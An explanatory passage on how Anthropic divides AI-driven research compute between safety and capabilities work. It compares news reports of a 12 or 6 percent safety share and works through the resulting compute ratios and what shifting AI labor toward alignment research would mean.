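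Anthropic's report on one week in July 2026 is the best public clue about how a company divides AI labor, but news outlets disagree about what its 12 percent figure measures. If safety research got 12 percent of the compute for R&D done by AI, as IT之家 reports, alignment would need an advantage of 7.3 with k equal to 1, or 2.7 with k equal to 0.5. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12 percent as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven work of every kind. If that is correct, the figure doesn't show how AI labor is split between safety and capabilities, and 16 to 1 remains the best estimate for research compute as a whole.

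A company can redirect AI labor much faster than human labor. Training a new alignment researcher takes years, and an engineer who makes chips run faster may not want to study deception. An AI agent can switch from one to the other as soon as someone gives it a different task. If Anthropic raised safety's share of R&D compute from 6 percent to a third, the ratio of other R&D compute to safety compute would fall from 16:1 to 2:1. Safety research would then need to make 2 times as much progress per unit of effort to keep up, or 1.4 times as much with diminishing returns. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has discussed reserving computing resources for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

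Such a shift would help most with faults that have good tests, because agents can work on those with little supervision. On other faults, the number of people who can judge the results would soon limit progress. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of Anthropic's R&D, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.
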